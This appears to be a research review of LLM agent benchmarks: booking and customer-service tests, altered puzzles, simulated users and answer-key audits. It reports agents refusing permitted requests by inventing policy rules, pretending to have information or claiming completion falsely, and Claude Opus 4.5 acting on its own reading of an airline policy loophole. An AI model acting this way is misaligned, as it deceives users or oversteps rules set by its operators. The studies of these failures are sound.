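On 400 pairs of requests, the 11 models detected 49.45% of the errors and objected to only 0.55% of the sound requests. At these rates, if 50 out of 1,000 requests contained an error, the models would catch about 25 of the errors and raise about 5 false alarms. This is strong evidence that they were not objecting indiscriminately. But the sound requests were ordinary ones that the visible data fully supported, so they don't show how a model would treat a rare request that the user means, such as eight train tickets for a man travelling alone.

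Chen and colleagues also describe two related benchmarks from 2025. PCBench tests whether models identify flawed premises without being prompted to, but doesn't score how they handle the flaw. MiP uses questions that lack a necessary piece of information, which led reasoning models into long and ineffective reasoning. In RPCBench, too, the longest reasoning went with worse answers. Models mentioned the error most often, in 63% of answers, when their reasoning was somewhat longer than the middle of the range, but in only 39% when it was in the longest tenth. The reason may be that harder requests take longer. After adjustment for the model, the type of error and the length of the input, detection levelled off instead of falling, but the quality of the full response still declined.

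### Famous puzzles with the difficulty removed

In a well-known puzzle, 100 closed lockers stand in a row. The first person opens all of them, the second closes every second one, the third changes every third one (opening it if closed, closing it if open), and so on through the 100th person. The question is how many lockers end up open.

Each locker changes once for every divisor of its number. Locker 12 changes six times, for 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, and ends closed. Only square numbers have an odd number of divisors, so the 10 lockers numbered 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100 end open.

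In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed the locker puzzle so that only the first two people walk past. The second person closes every second locker, so 50 stay open and the solution doesn't require divisors. Gemini answered 10 to both versions, which is correct only for the original.

Malek and colleagues call these altered versions "unpuzzles" and made 97 of them, keeping the wording as close as possible to the original. The table shows how often models gave the right final answer to each version. The last column is the share of unpuzzles that a model answered wrongly with a solution that nearly matched the one for the original puzzle.

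| Model | Original puzzles | Unpuzzles | Reused the original solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4% | 38.1% | 37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 14% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 21% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | Not assessed |

A model can also make this error and still give the correct final answer. In another puzzle, 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons live on an island, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. If there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered that this was possible, but only by adapting the algebra for the original puzzle. It never mentioned the pairing, and its argument did not show that the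 chameleons could all reach the same colour.

To check whether models could follow the simpler logic, Malek and colleagues reworded 64 of the unpuzzles. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever fans of two different teams meet. All nine models they tested did better on the reworded versions, by 5 points (o3) to 19 points (GPT-4o). This suggests the familiar wording caused some of the errors.

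People writing unpuzzles were instructed to keep only those that still fooled large models, so the scores overstate how often a typical altered puzzle would cause an error. This selection may also explain part of the improvement after rewording, since the reworded versions did not have to fool a model to be included.

#### Newer models

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in later models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One of their riddles is about a cowboy who arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that his horse is called Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the solution is that Monday comes three days after Friday.

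Nine models answered 30 such pairs ten times each. They were right on 84.9% of the real riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 human participants were right on 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models were looking for a trick. The more exactly a model could reproduce a riddle from its opening words, the more often it solved that riddle and the less often it solved the altered version.

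Expecting a trick is statistically reasonable, because almost every text worded like a riddle contains one. Fascendini and colleagues accept that this may explain the models' errors, but argue that the models still did not check whether this question needed a trick. The people in the study read the same wording and mostly answered it literally.

The first answer key was too strict. It accepted only trick answers to real riddles and only literal answers to altered ones, but some questions had valid answers of both kinds. Accepting all valid answers raised people's score on the real riddles from 36.7% to 50.5%. The models did clearly worse on altered riddles under either key.

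None of the models used an extended reasoning mode, which might have helped, though results from other tests are mixed. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) tested models on physics problems where a familiar formula no longer applies. A textbook example is the simple pendulum formula, which fails for very wide swings. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and MiniMax-M3 scored 12 to 32 points lower on one set of these problems than on problems where the formula holds. On a second set, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 showed no detectable drop. Turning reasoning on cut the gap for one version of Gemma 4 from 28 points to 13, but widened it for three other models.

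The error also occurs in medical questions, where the consequences are more serious. *MedEinst* (2026) changed medical cases so that the familiar diagnosis no longer fitted. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than less capable models on the original cases, but wrongly gave the familiar diagnosis more often on the altered ones, with a "bias trap rate" of 60.9%. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found that 11 models solved 25 well-known logic puzzles almost perfectly but did significantly worse than people on 149 altered versions.

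*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) contains an especially clear case of a model replacing what the user wrote. The rabbit problem behind the Fibonacci numbers is to work out how many pairs there will be if each pair keeps breeding. In the altered version, the first pair is "permanently infertile", so the number of pairs never changes. A model without extended reasoning answered correctly. A reasoning model read the condition but dismissed its literal meaning as trivial, took it to mean "temporarily infertile" and went back to the Fibonacci numbers. A booking agent that reasoned this way could decide that a user who asked for "eight tickets" must mean one.

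### Does curing one error worsen the other?

Accepting nonsense and solving the wrong puzzle could have a common cause. A model that responds to a question's form will give a technical explanation of pyloric resonance because the question sounds technical, and will look for a trick in the altered cowboy riddle because it still sounds like a riddle. Closer reading would reduce both errors. Greater suspicion might help with nonsense, but it might also make a model doubt sensible questions that look odd.

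Five models appear in both Arena's results and those of Malek and colleagues.

| Model | Clear pushback on nonsense | Correct on unpuzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 3% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 26% | 74.2% |

Models that rejected more nonsense were mostly better at altered puzzles (unpuzzles) too. The only exception was that GPT-4o did better than Gemma 3 on nonsense and worse on unpuzzles. Scores were much lower on nonsense than on unpuzzles, though, and five models are too few to establish a general relationship.

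The 2026 results look different. Claude's 4.5 and 4.6 models lead on BullshitBench, but Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the two largest drops between real and altered riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop, although it rejected only 37% of the nonsense. Being good at rejecting nonsense evidently did not stop Opus 4.6 from answering as if the altered riddles contained tricks. That ability may not have caused the drop either, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had the other large drop and rarely rejects nonsense.

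Extended reasoning is the only remedy with results on both nonsense questions and altered puzzles. Arena found that turning it on made several families of models worse at rejecting nonsense, perhaps because training for reasoning rewards solving whatever problem the model receives. On altered problems, it sometimes improved performance, as with Gemma 4, and sometimes worsened it. The reasoning models that Malek and colleagues tested did relatively well on unpuzzles, but most of them were also newer. These results suggest a possible trade-off in some models, but a proper test would give the same model both nonsense and altered puzzles, with reasoning on and off.

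Anyone who trains a model to object to requests should also test it on requests that are rare but intended. A booking agent that learned to question every unusual number would catch a booking for minus 2 people, but it would also needlessly question everyone who really wanted eight tickets. RPCBench's false-alarm rate of 0.55% is encouraging, but none of its sound requests were deliberately unusual.

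### How far the results apply to bookings

A model in these tests can't cause harm by guessing, because nothing gets booked, and there are no records to compare with its answer. If an assistant in RPCBench claims to have added a bicycle light to the cart, the judges can mark this as false because the assistant had no cart tool. If it had one, they would have to look at the cart to know whether the claim was true.

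The user also can't reply in a single-question test. RPCBench gives full marks for a good clarifying question but doesn't test whether the model would use the reply well. Suppose an assistant asks whether "−2" in a booking request was a typing error, and the user insists on −2. A single-question test would have ended with a perfect score before the assistant had to decide whether to refuse or pretend to make the booking.

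Scores also depend on the choice of questions. An earlier version of BullshitBench had 55 nonsense questions on general subjects. The chat version of GPT-5.5 clearly rejected 8 of them (15%), compared with 34% of the specialised questions in the later version. Chen and colleagues warn that their benchmark doesn't estimate how often real users make such mistakes.

The wording of these questions may also signal that they are tests. The phrase "How is this possible?" suggests a trick, and a dense string of unrelated jargon may lead a model to treat the question as a test. An ordinary booking with a mistaken opening time or a stray minus sign has no such signal. Models may therefore treat everyday requests as trick questions less often than they do riddles, and miss more errors in them than in a test made up entirely of nonsense.

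## Human users, and how well simulated users stand in for them

The simulated users in these tests mostly receive goals that fit what the system can do. Real customers usually don't know its limits, so they may ask whether a restaurant allows dogs when the database has no field for that. To find out how the system handles such requests, researchers need human users, or simulated users who behave like them.

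### People who don't know the system's limits

The crowd workers who played tourists for MultiWOZ followed instructions built from the system's own slots, so they acted like people who already knew what to ask for. In *Revealing User Familiarity Bias in Task-Oriented Dialogue via Interactive Evaluation*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2024) call this user-familiarity bias and provide early direct evidence of its effects.

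The researchers recruited 20 employees of a technology company and randomly assigned each person a closed or open goal. Ten people had closed goals, taken from the restaurant and hotel tasks in MultiWOZ. The other ten had open goals, which combined part of a MultiWOZ goal with up to two requests the system didn't support, such as gluten-free food or a place that accepts pets. A language model suggested the unsupported requests, and the researchers chose among them by hand.

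Each participant was due to hold five conversations with GALAXY, a 2022 booking system with only 109 million parameters. Of the 49 conversations with open goals, 45 (92%) had significant problems, and the other four ended normally and without any inconvenience to the user. Of the 50 conversations with closed goals, 26 (52%) also had significant problems, so the unsupported requests in the open goals raised the share by 40 percentage points. Participants didn't get better at avoiding trouble over their five attempts.

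Kim and colleagues also labelled the errors in the system's replies. The table shows how common each was.

| Error | Closed goals | Open goals |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant reply | 14.6% | 23.4% |
| Pretending | 2.4% | 23.6% |
| Contradicting an earlier reply | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Needless repetition | 4.8% | 6.6% |
| Awkward or ungrammatical reply | 4.8% | 3.7% |
| Other | 2.9% | 2.7% |

A system is "pretending" when it acts as if it can handle a request beyond its scope, or answers a question without any way to check the answer. When one participant asked whether the restaurant Wagamama was pet-friendly, GALAXY replied that it was and offered to book a table, although its database contained nothing about pets.

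Participants complained about repetition and irrelevant replies, but they didn't report the agent's pretending as an inconvenience. They had no way of knowing that the answer about pets was made up, so some of the four trouble-free conversations may also have contained false answers. A customer satisfaction survey would miss the same problem.

GALAXY predates current assistants, so its error rates are weak evidence of how they perform. Kim and colleagues also tested GPT-4-turbo on one example of each main type of error. It handled most of them better, and replied that it had no information about a guesthouse's cancellation policy. But it told the user that Wagamama did not allow pets, though it had no information about that either. The set-up may have contributed, because the model first had to choose from a fixed list of actions designed for ordinary bookings, such as "inform" and "recommend".

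### A simulator that was harder to please than people

*Exploring ReAct Prompting for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Elizabeth, Veyret and colleagues, 2025) tested booking agents with both people and a simulated user. In ReAct, a language model repeatedly writes a thought, calls a tool and reads the result. The agents used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and the MultiWOZ database.

The researchers first had a language model play the user, but it couldn't tell when its goal had been met, and it sometimes began playing the agent. Elizabeth and colleagues reproduce two examples in the 2024 preprint. In one, the simulated user asks the agent what type of car it needs for the taxi. In the other, it offers the agent a table for 8 at Pizza Hut at 5:45 pm, using details it made up.

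They therefore switched to an older, rule-based simulator, which works through a list of the user's remaining wishes and uses a small language model to interpret the agent's replies. They also had 20 volunteers chat with the GPT-3.5 agent and with a conventional system that follows handwritten rules. The volunteers did not choose which one they got.

| System | Success, 1,000 simulated conversations | Success, 95 conversations with people | Satisfaction of people |
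|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rules | 83.8% | 60.0% | 54.1% |
| GPT-3.5 with ReAct | 28.2% | 50.5% | 65.5% |

The gap in success shrank from 56 points in simulation to less than 10 with people, which is small enough to be due to chance. It shrank partly because the simulator often misinterpreted the agent's free-form replies and repeated itself, whereas people could read them easily. A poor simulated user can make an agent look worse than it is.

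However, a program checked the simulated bookings against the goal, while the volunteers judged for themselves whether they had succeeded, so the two success rates don't measure quite the same thing. Elizabeth and colleagues attribute the GPT-3.5 agent's higher satisfaction rating to its polite, natural and confident replies. That confidence could also have persuaded some volunteers that a wrong booking was right, so the agent's success rate with people may be too high.

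### People and language models on the same tasks

Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated customers of τ-bench with people and kept the agent the same. The larger one, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues), had 451 people play the customers in all 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. It then had 31 language models play the same customers.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. It succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate users or human behaviour, but Zhou and colleagues think these models were simply bad at following the role instructions.

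Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a person might say only that they needed help with a return. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, and people in 15%. It also changed its approach in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people, who were more likely to complain. These counts come from matching words and phrases across whole conversations, so they don't show how users reacted to any particular mistake by the agent.

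Zhou and colleagues combine six comparisons between simulated and human users into an index from 0 to 100, covering four aspects of behaviour, user ratings and the agent's success rate. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users. For instance, the newer GPT-5 scored 72.4, below Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7. When the researchers rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to make it behave more like the study's participants, its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 in a small trial.

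#### Which people?

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria as users for 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the tasks, they first ran every shop task five times with a simulated user, then picked three at each level of success, from none out of five to five out of five. The simulated success rate on the 18 tasks was therefore 50% by design.

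With American participants, the agent's overall success rate was 45.2%, fairly close to its rate with the simulated user. The rate was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. The success rate with the simulated user was therefore about right on average for the first group but more than 10 points too high for the second. The agent performed the right operation with the wrong values in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English.

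An average can also look accurate because errors in opposite directions cancel out. To prevent this, Seshadri and colleagues compare success rates at each level of difficulty and add up the absolute differences:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|$$

Here $s_i$ is the agent's success rate on tasks at level *i*, and $w_i$ is the share of human conversations at that level. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 15.1 points for American participants, although the overall averages differed by only about 5.

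On the tasks that had always failed with the simulated user, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Part of that gap probably comes from how the researchers picked the tasks. An agent that completes a task one time in five will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so some tasks that looked impossible were probably only hard. This explanation doesn't work as well for the tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, where the agent succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

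#### Whose mistake was it?

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. The user alone caused 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. Some participants misunderstood their instructions or followed only part of them.

This makes the lower success rate with people harder to interpret. A participant can cause a failure by forgetting to mention the second item on an instruction sheet, but a real customer who wants to return two items doesn't have to remember them from a sheet. Part of the 14-point difference that Zhou and colleagues found may therefore arise because language models follow their instructions more closely, not because they are easier customers to serve. People playing a role are better evidence than simulated users of how customers write, but weaker evidence of how firmly customers stick to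 their goals.

Participants' opinions don't settle who was right, either. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures and in about 67% of those it scored as successes, so the automatic score was almost unrelated to what users thought. But users can't see the database, so they may believe an agent that falsely claims to have finished. They may also mark a conversation as unsuccessful when the agent correctly refused something the policy forbids.

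### Goal drift

A simulated user can also stop pursuing the goal it was given. For example, simulated users in *clem:todd* asked for a table for minus 2 people and then agreed to 2. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* describes a way to measure this goal drift.

GPT-4o first splits the written goal into parts. After each exchange, another language model updates the status of every part. A task or requirement starts as "incomplete" and can become "attempted" or "complete". "Attempted" means the user made a sufficient effort but something outside their control, such as a limit of the system, prevented success. A rule about how the user should behave starts as "aligned" and switches permanently to "misaligned" if the user breaks it. The score is the share of parts that end as aligned, attempted or complete.

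The researchers wrote 150 harder goals based on MultiWOZ because even a small model could follow over 95% of the original ones. The table shows how well Qwen2.5-72B, a larger relative of the model that played the user in *clem:todd*, followed the harder goals.

| Part of the goal | Example | Kept to |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the user | The user lives in New York | 72.0% |
| Rules for behaviour | Reveal little about yourself | 31.0% |
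| Tasks | Book a flight | 91.0% |
| Requirements | Add one checked bag | 93.3% |
| Preferences | Choose the cheapest flight | 90.2% |

Across five models and three sets of goals, simulated users failed on about 10% to 40% of the parts of their goals, averaged over the five types of part. The share of conversations that went wrong may differ, because a conversation can contain many parts and one broken rule may not affect the result.

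In about 50 conversations with two small models, the most common failure, at 33%, was confusing or forgetting parts of the goal. Another 23% of failures directly contradicted the goal, such as inventing a credit card number when, according to the goal, the user didn't have the card details. In 21%, the simulated user ended the conversation too early or didn't end it at all. The rest came from running out of turns or getting stuck on one part of the goal.

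Automatic tracking is imperfect. When people tracked 30 of the conversations by hand, they agreed with the model on 85.7% of statuses overall, but only 72.7% of those for behavioural rules.

#### What reduces it

The simplest remedy is to show the simulated user the status of its goal before each message. This raised the average score by up to 5.4 points, but on the hard MultiWOZ goals, Gemma 3 27B's score fell from 83.0% to 73.9%.

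Training worked better. The researchers generated 1,000 conversations in which a large model reasoned about its progress, and they trained two small models on these conversations. They then used reinforcement learning to reward messages that fitted the goal. On the hard MultiWOZ goals, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 61.3% to 75.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.9% to 80.0%.

Most of that improvement was in completing tasks and stating preferences. After training, Llama-3.1-8B kept to facts about the user less often (59.0%, down from 73.6%) and still broke more than half of the behavioural rules. The same tracking method produced both the training rewards and the final scores, which may make the gains look larger than they are.

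#### A user who should have said no

One example of drift is a customer who accepts store credit when the agent offers it, even though the customer's goal rules it out. The user who agrees to a table for 2 instead of minus 2 looks similar. Goal tracking could let a test distinguish that user from a more determined one. If the user repeats "minus 2" and the agent explains that it can't book such a table, the requirement should end as "attempted", because the simulated user kept to its goal. If the user says "yes, 2" at the agent's first question, the requirement should remain incomplete, and the test could rerun the conversation instead of counting it as the agent's failure.

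People sometimes accept corrections, so a simulated user that accepts one hasn't necessarily drifted from its goal. A user who typed a stray dash should accept a correction from −2 to 2, but one who really wanted to rule out store credit should refuse store credit. The written goal therefore needs to specify whether an odd value is a mistake or intended, which "−2 people" alone doesn't do. Simulated users also complain less and change course more readily than people, so they probably accept some corrections that a determined person would reject. None of the comparisons with people measured this directly.

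### Changing the user and keeping the task

Goal drift is a bigger problem with difficult simulated users, since an agent may fail only because the user has made the task impossible. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked 872 conversations from τ-Trait, an earlier test with impatient, confused, sceptical or incoherent users. In 28.0% of them, the simulated user made an error serious enough to undermine the task.

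Their own method, TIPER, searches for user behaviour that makes a particular agent fail while leaving the task solvable. It starts by running a few conversations with an ordinary simulated user. GPT-5.5 reads them and rewrites the user's persona, a general description of how the user behaves, to target a weakness in the agent. The new persona advances only if the agent does worse with it. Two other models then read the failed conversations and reject the persona if more than 5% of the failures involve a serious error by the user. After up to 15 rounds, the researchers test the most difficult persona on new tasks.

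These judges have instructions about customers who accept corrections. A conversation is valid if the customer asks for a refund to a credit card, learns that they paid with a gift card, and agrees to a refund to the gift card, because they were wrong about a fact. It is invalid if the task requires a refund to the credit card and the customer insists on store credit, because they have abandoned the goal.

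Xie and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 in 12 settings, and the agent's score dropped in every one, by 5.8 to 33.7 points. The table shows the four customer-service settings, which come from a later version of τ-bench.

| Setting | Ordinary user | Evolved persona | Drop, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 81.5% | 56.2% | 25.3 (12.3 to 38.9) |
| Airline | 86.7% | 76.7% | 10.0 (−7.2 to 27.8) |
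| Shop | 78.4% | 71.6% | 6.8 (−5.6 to 19.8) |
| Banking | 33.3% | 27.5% | 5.8 (−8.2 to 19.9) |

Only the telecom result is clearly not due to chance. The researchers also ran the search for seven agents in four areas (telecom, mathematics, coding and delivery). All 28 scores fell, by a median of 22.9 points, although 8 of the drops, taken individually, could be due to chance.

The agent seems to be at fault in most of the failures. Human reviewers read 150 failed conversations that the automatic judges had accepted. They confirmed that the user had kept to the task in 148 and identified a specific mistake by the agent in 143.

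It is less clear how many real customers behave like these personas. When a different model played the same telecom persona, the drop shrank from 25.3 points to less than 5. On Zhou and colleagues' index, the evolved shop customers scored 74.3, compared with 72.0 for ordinary simulated customers and 92.5 for people. Shim and colleagues' earlier, simpler simulated user, which only sends half-finished messages, scored 79.6.

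#### How the agents failed

Xie and colleagues compared failed conversations with successful ones on the same tasks and named six types of failure.

| Failure | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Trusting unverified reports | Accepts the user's description of a problem without checking it |
| Committing too early | Makes a change that can't be repeated before asking what else the user needs |
| Spurious constraint inference | Refuses a combination of requests that is actually allowed |
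| Abandoning conditional requests | Gives up on "do this only if..." although it could check the condition |
| Assuming a tool is unavailable | Skips part of the task although it has the right tool |
| Incomplete search | Acts on the first workable option without looking at the others |

Spurious constraint inference is the opposite of pretending, because the agent treats a feasible request as infeasible. In one shop task, a customer wants to send a laptop order to a different address, swap the laptop for another model and change a watch in a separate order. When an ordinary simulated user mentions everything early on, GPT-5.4 makes all the changes. The evolved persona brings up one thing at a time, but has mentioned everything before the agent acts. GPT-5.4 summarises all the changes and gets a "yes". It then wrongly says that the policy allows only one change to the laptop order, and asks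 the customer to choose. The customer picks the address and never gets the other laptop.

This request is ordinary, and only the order in which the customer explained it changed. Xie and colleagues didn't test unusual goals, but an agent that invents rules for ordinary requests may well invent them for rare ones too, such as a lone traveller's order for eight train tickets.

### How often do real users ask for something implausible?

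None of these studies measures how often human users make implausible requests. The 92% figure from Kim and colleagues is the share of conversations that went badly after the researchers added unsupported requests. Researchers also gave the participants in the τ-bench studies their goals. The closest figure is the share of ChatGPT conversations that Yang and colleagues classed as difficult, but that class covers much more than implausible requests, and probably few of the conversations were about bookings.

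The rate can determine whether an agent should ask about "−2" or book for 2 and mention the change, as in the earlier worked example.

A company could count from its logs how often users type such values. To learn what those users meant, it would need its assistant to ask "Did you mean 2?" and record the answers.

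## Audits of benchmark answer keys

A conversation can count as a failure because the answer key is wrong, even if the simulated user keeps to its goal and the agent responds well. When Yao and colleagues built τ-bench, they revised each task until they were satisfied that it allowed only one final database state. Several groups have since checked the tasks and found many keys under which good responses count as failures, as well as keys that an agent can match without doing anything.

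### Faults in the airline tasks

HAL, a Princeton University project that compares AI agents, lists known issues with 24 of the 50 airline tasks on its *Benchmark* page and now bases its main results on the other 26. The best of its 13 agents scored 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the 26.

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon give the most detailed list of errors in *SABER* (2025). They reviewed every airline and shop task by hand and released a corrected set, τ-Bench Verified, in December 2025. The table shows the four kinds of fault that Princeton describes, with examples from both sources.

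| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong key | The key books tickets for Aarav and Evelyn, but the customer's instructions name Raj and Liam |
| Key that contradicts the policy | The key cancels a flight that the policy does not allow the agent to cancel |
| Underspecified task | The customer wants to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the key accepts only one |
| Past date | The customer asks for something that is impossible because the date has already passed |

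Underspecified tasks are the most common problem. Cuadron and colleagues found that the customer's instructions lacked necessary detail in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 shop tasks. Asking the customer may not help, because the simulated user doesn't have the missing detail either. If it chooses between two cards at random, for example, a careful agent passes about half the time.

Cuadron and colleagues estimate that errors in the answer keys limited scores to roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the shop tasks. An agent can still exceed these limits if it breaks the policy in the same way as a wrong key.

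Their corrections outnumber the scoring errors, though. Some only remove an unnecessary calculation from the key or allow the agent to make the same changes in a different order, which should not affect scores in a test that compares final databases.

At least one correction is questionable. A customer says that someone has already approved a cancellation by phone. In the original key, the agent looks up the booking and leaves it unchanged, but in the corrected key it cancels the booking. An agent that refused to cancel without evidence of the approval would pass under the original key and fail under the corrected one. Xie and colleagues counted trusting customers' unverified reports as a typical failure of GPT-5.4, so this correction may have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

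### How the corrections changed scores

Cuadron and colleagues ran three models on both versions and averaged three runs.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

On the airline tasks, GPT-5 went from last place to first. The original differences of a few points were too small to rank the models reliably with only 50 tasks, but GPT-5's final 20-point lead over Qwen3 is probably real. The gains come partly from better answer keys and partly from detail that Cuadron and colleagues added to the customers' instructions, which makes the tasks easier.

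Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made its own corrections to the airline tasks in τ²-bench, the 2025 successor to τ-bench. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 gives scores before and after the corrections. Opus 4.5 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.1% and 70.0% on the original tasks, about the limit that Cuadron and colleagues estimated. On the corrected tasks they scored 87.8% and 77.4%, a difference of about 10 points that the faulty keys had hidden.

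Faulty tasks also distort measures of consistency. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined records of airline conversations and found that pass^5, the chance of succeeding five times out of five, was understated by nearly 50% because of task errors and ambiguities. Ambiguity is especially damaging to this measure because an agent that resolves an ambiguous task the way the annotator did half the time gets 0.5 for that task on a single attempt but only about 0.03 (0.5⁵) on pass^5.

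In March 2026 Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues built the original test, released τ³-bench, with corrections based partly on Amazon's audit and on suggestions from Anthropic. The project's page, *tau2 bench*, reports more than 75 fixes. They remove incorrect expected actions, clarify ambiguous instructions, correct impossible constraints, and specify what a customer should do when a first choice isn't available. MultiWOZ specified such fallbacks from the start by providing substitute values.

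Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for agents. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points but left the order of 19 agents nearly unchanged. A faulty benchmark may therefore still help a company choose the best agent, but the company can't rely on the score to estimate how often that agent will fail.

### Wrong keys, narrow keys and real disputes

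A good response can fail to match the key for three reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

| Problem | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The key is wrong | A shop customer exchanges an item, and the key "exchanges" it for the identical item, which the policy forbids | Replace the key |
| The key is too narrow | A customer wants the second-cheapest flight, two itineraries qualify, and the key accepts one | Accept both |
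| People reasonably disagree about the right response | The policy forbids changing a cheap ticket but allows an upgrade to one that can be changed | Decide what the policy means and write it down |

Careful reading is enough to correct a wrong answer key or widen a narrow one. Real disputes are harder because the text does not settle them. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) similarly distinguishes annotation conflicts, where no reading of the policy permits the key, from policy loopholes, where the key reflects one of several defensible readings.

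It isn't always clear whether an answer key is wrong or the policy is ambiguous. Under the airline's policy, an agent may offer a certificate to a customer with a delayed flight "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" the reservation. Some keys award the certificate to customers who keep their flights. Cuadron and colleagues treat these keys as plainly wrong and remove the certificate, while Cao treats them as a lenient reading of an ambiguous clause. The strict reading seems more natural, and agents consistently adopt it. In 24 attempts at the two tasks that Cao examined, agents matched the lenient key only once.

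Cao first looked for loopholes without reading any conversations, checking whether each rule covered the situation, what happened at its limits, how it combined with other rules, and what it assumed without stating. This turned up 15 loopholes in the airline policy and 2 in the shop policy. Cao then examined failed attempts and found that seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on a loophole.

Three models attempted each task four times. They succeeded in 37% of attempts at the seven tasks and 51% of attempts at the rest. Part of this gap comes from the selection method, since a task could join the seven only if at least one attempt had failed. GPT-5's success rate was 64.5% on the other tasks and 32.1% on the seven, while the other two models each did about 5 points worse on the seven. Cao argues that if the tasks were merely difficult, the strongest model should have suffered least. This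 evidence is only suggestive because it comes from just seven tasks.

None of the shop tasks depended on a loophole, even though the policy has two. One is that it doesn't specify whether a customer can cancel an order after modifying it. But once an agent modifies an order, the shop's software rejects further changes, so agents can't act on different readings of the policy. The airline's software makes fewer checks and leaves the agent to decide matters such as whether a customer may cancel.

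### Claude Opus 4.5 and the basic economy ticket

The clearest dispute is about basic economy, the airline's cheapest class. The policy forbids changing a basic economy flight, but it lets any passenger change cabin and passengers in other cabins change flights. It doesn't specify whether a basic economy passenger can change cabin and then change flights.

In Anthropic's tests in November 2025, simulated customers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to change basic economy flights. The answer key required the agent to refuse. Opus 4.5 instead found that it could upgrade the customer to economy, with the customer paying the difference, and then change the flight. In some cases it considered moving the customer back to basic economy afterwards. Another approach was to cancel the booking and make a new one for the desired dates, which it reasoned was not a "modification". Both approaches lowered its score.

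The model expressed sympathy for the customers in its reasoning, writing "This is heartbreaking" when one needed to reschedule after a death in the family. Anthropic reports that the model looked for such routes at several stages of its training without being instructed to.

One reading is that Opus 4.5 found a helpful solution using only operations that the policy allows, and the customer paid for the better ticket. A good travel agent might well suggest the same thing. On this reading, refusing would have withheld an option the customer was entitled to, and the score of zero is a false failure.

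The other reading is that Opus 4.5 evaded the policy's purpose, and the answer key is right. An airline sells basic economy cheaply because the customer gives up the right to change flights. If any customer can get that right back when it becomes useful, the restriction has little effect. A human employee who noticed the gap could ask a supervisor whether the airline would allow it, but Opus 4.5 acted on its own interpretation.

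The argument for a helpful solution is much stronger if the customer stays in the higher cabin. Suppose basic economy costs $100 and economy costs $160. A customer who upgrades, changes flights and stays in economy has paid the full $160 for a ticket that includes changes. If the customer then moves back to basic economy and gets the $60 refunded, they have changed flights on an economy ticket for the price of a basic one. The airline is unlikely to have intended this, even if each step is allowed.

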